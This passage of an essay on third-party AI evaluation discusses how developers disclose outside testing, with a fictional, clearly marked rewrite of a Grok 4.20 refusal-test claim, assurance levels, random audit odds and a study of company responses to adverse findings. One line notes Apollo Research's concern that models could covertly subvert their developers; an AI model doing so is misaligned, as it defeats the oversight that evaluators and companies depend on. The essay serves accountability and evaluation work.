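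METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic shows that an organisation can publish most of this record even when the evidence is secret. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the work ran for about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, and drew on internal data and employee interviews. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, though companies give it access and tokens. METR also disclosed that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but that METR had the right to tell readers whether Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they were meant to protect, so even a careful account of them left gaps.

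### Rewriting a real claim

The model card for Grok 4.20 states that xAI gave "third-party evaluators access to an early snapshot" to test its refusal policy. An outsider has nothing to check except the model's name and the purpose of the test. In the version below, everything in italics, including the evaluator, is fictional and is not evidence of what happened at xAI.

> *Northgate Testing* tested *snapshot 0227* of Grok 4.20 against our refusal policy *from 2 to 20 March, and sent us its findings on 23 March, a week before release*. *We paid it a fixed fee. It has had no other ties to us or our competitors in the past four years.* It could *query the model with the filters on or off, but could not read the model's reasoning or train it further*. It made *600 harmful requests about biology and cyberattacks, with up to ten attempts at each*. *With the filters on, two graders found that the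 model gave real help with 42 requests (7%, with a 95% confidence interval of 5% to 9%), compared with 66 (11%) for our previous model. With the filters off, it helped with 138 (23%).* *We trained the model further after this test and did not repeat it.* *Northgate approved this paragraph. We could redact its report, and removed only the wording of its jailbreaks.*

Northgate could now contradict the developer on almost every point. If it had found real help in 80 cases instead of 42, or had received access on 16 March instead of 2 March, its files would show this. Customers could see that the version they were using was not snapshot 0227. A second evaluator could make 600 requests of its own and check whether it got a similar rate.

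The new version is also less flattering because it shows that the model sometimes gave real help and that nobody repeated the test on the final version. The developer might have good answers to both points, but readers of the original sentence would not know to ask about them.

This passage is too long for an executive summary, where many readers stop. The summary could instead give the main result and its main limitation in one sentence: "*Northgate Testing* found that an earlier snapshot gave real help with *7%* of harmful requests." That is only a few words longer than "external testing produced findings consistent with our assessment", and the evaluator could check it against its own report.

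### How much rests on the company's word?

Even a complete record can leave it unclear which facts the evaluator established and which it accepted without checking. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show how much a conclusion depends on the company's word. This dependence decreases from AAL-1, which covers audits of limited length, to AAL-4, which requires continuous verification that should work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor.

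According to RockCyber, a security consultancy, the proposal treats AAL-1 as the starting point for frontier AI and wants the leading developers to reach AAL-2 soon, while AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. RockCyber advises buyers of ordinary AI products to ask whether the assessor saw non-public information under secure access or only what the company had published, rather than adopt the labels wholesale.

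METR's evaluations have relied on developers in different ways. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR ran its own tests but assumed that four assurances from OpenAI were true. At Anthropic in the autumn, it examined internal data for weeks and interviewed staff, which gave it more chances to notice inconsistencies. But Anthropic supplied the data, and METR would have found it hard to detect any omitted records.

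A level would be a useful summary, but developers might quote it the way they now quote "external testing". Two assessments at AAL-1 could rely on the company for different facts. The record should also sort the evidence into what the evaluator tested itself, what it read in company records and what the company told it. In the fictional Grok example, the evaluator measured how often the model gave harmful help. If the developer had added that later training did not affect refusals, that would have been the developer's own assertion.

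Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers make specific safety claims, which embedded evaluators would try to verify or falsify before reporting their findings publicly. This would make the claims easier to check, because readers could see the basis for each one separately. The proposal addresses the danger that models covertly subvert their developers, and Apollo calls its principles a minimal starting point.

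### What a full record can't prevent

A complete record can still be false. The pollution auditors in Gujarat signed their names to exact readings, many of which were false. A record of AI testing would deter false claims only if someone sometimes checked it.

The checks don't have to cover every record. Suppose a regulator picks one record in ten at random and examines it thoroughly enough to find any falsehood. A company that falsifies one record has a 10% chance of being caught. If it falsifies five, the chance rises to 41% (1 − 0.9⁵). Whether that deters a company depends on the penalty and on how much it gains from the lie.

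Keeping records also takes time away from testing. One day of paperwork would use up a tenth of a ten-business-day evaluation. According to Bak-Coleman, AEF-1 is about 19 pages long, while a widely used conflict-of-interest policy for medical journals is about one page. The developer could reduce the evaluator's work by filling in the version, access, dates and publication terms, which it knows before testing starts, and asking the evaluator to correct any errors.

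A stricter standard might also lead companies to make fewer claims, since a company could avoid disclosing the seven facts by not mentioning outside testing. A rule that requires companies to say whether or not they used outside testers removes this option. California's law already does roughly that for assessments of catastrophic risk.

Companies might also commission fewer tests if they had to publish every bad result. They could hire a consultant for a private trial run, fix whatever it uncovered and then commission the test they planned to report. The fixes would improve safety, but the published result would make the model's development look smoother than it was. A limited search found no study of whether disclosure duties make AI companies claim less or test less.

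A full record of one test doesn't show how many others the developer commissioned. As the earlier calculations showed, a clean report means much less if the developer picked it from five or ten. The developer should list every outside assessment it commissioned for the model, including any that the evaluator abandoned. An evaluator missing from the list could object if its contract allowed it to disclose that it had done the work.

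Some evaluators may learn to produce good paperwork for easy tests. ISED supports reporting templates but warns that overly rigid ones could encourage gaming. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns that a badly designed assessment system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". For example, when asked about a danger nobody tested for, a company might point to a narrow but flawlessly documented test.

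### Do companies act on what evaluators find?

Casper, Singh and colleagues looked for public evidence that AI companies act on outside findings, and usually found none. In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026), they examined 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.

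The researchers narrowed these down to 211 adverse findings that came from empirical work, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and might pose a credible safety hazard under the developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk. For 154 of the 179 (86%), they found no public documentation of a specific and proportionate response by the company.

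They defined such a response as a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company itself had to document it publicly and explicitly attribute it to the finding. A general statement that the company takes safety seriously would not count, nor would a fix that the company never mentioned or didn't connect to the evaluator's work.

The 86% therefore measures missing public evidence and doesn't show that companies ignored 154 serious problems. A company may have fixed a fault quietly to avoid drawing attackers to it, or replaced the model before fixing the fault. It may also have disagreed with the finding, particularly if the evaluator worked without its cooperation. Casper and colleagues acknowledge this limitation by describing their conclusion as "based on available information".

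Companies would need to have dealt privately with at least 65 of the 154 findings (42%) for the share without a response to fall below half. That is possible, but outsiders can't confirm it, so a developer that did fix the problems can't get credit for it.

Governments rarely stepped in. The researchers documented some policy uptake for 40 of the 211 adverse findings (19%), and only one of those involved binding action. They compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and concluded that formal mechanisms for response, repair and follow-up would make companies act more consistently.

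One remedy is an eighth entry in the record, where the company reports what it did about each adverse finding or why it did nothing. The evaluator could then check any fix by rerunning the test, as SecureBio did after OpenAI repaired a variant of GPT-6.2 Astra. Under the definition Casper and colleagues used, even that repair would count as a response only if OpenAI had described it publicly and credited SecureBio's finding.
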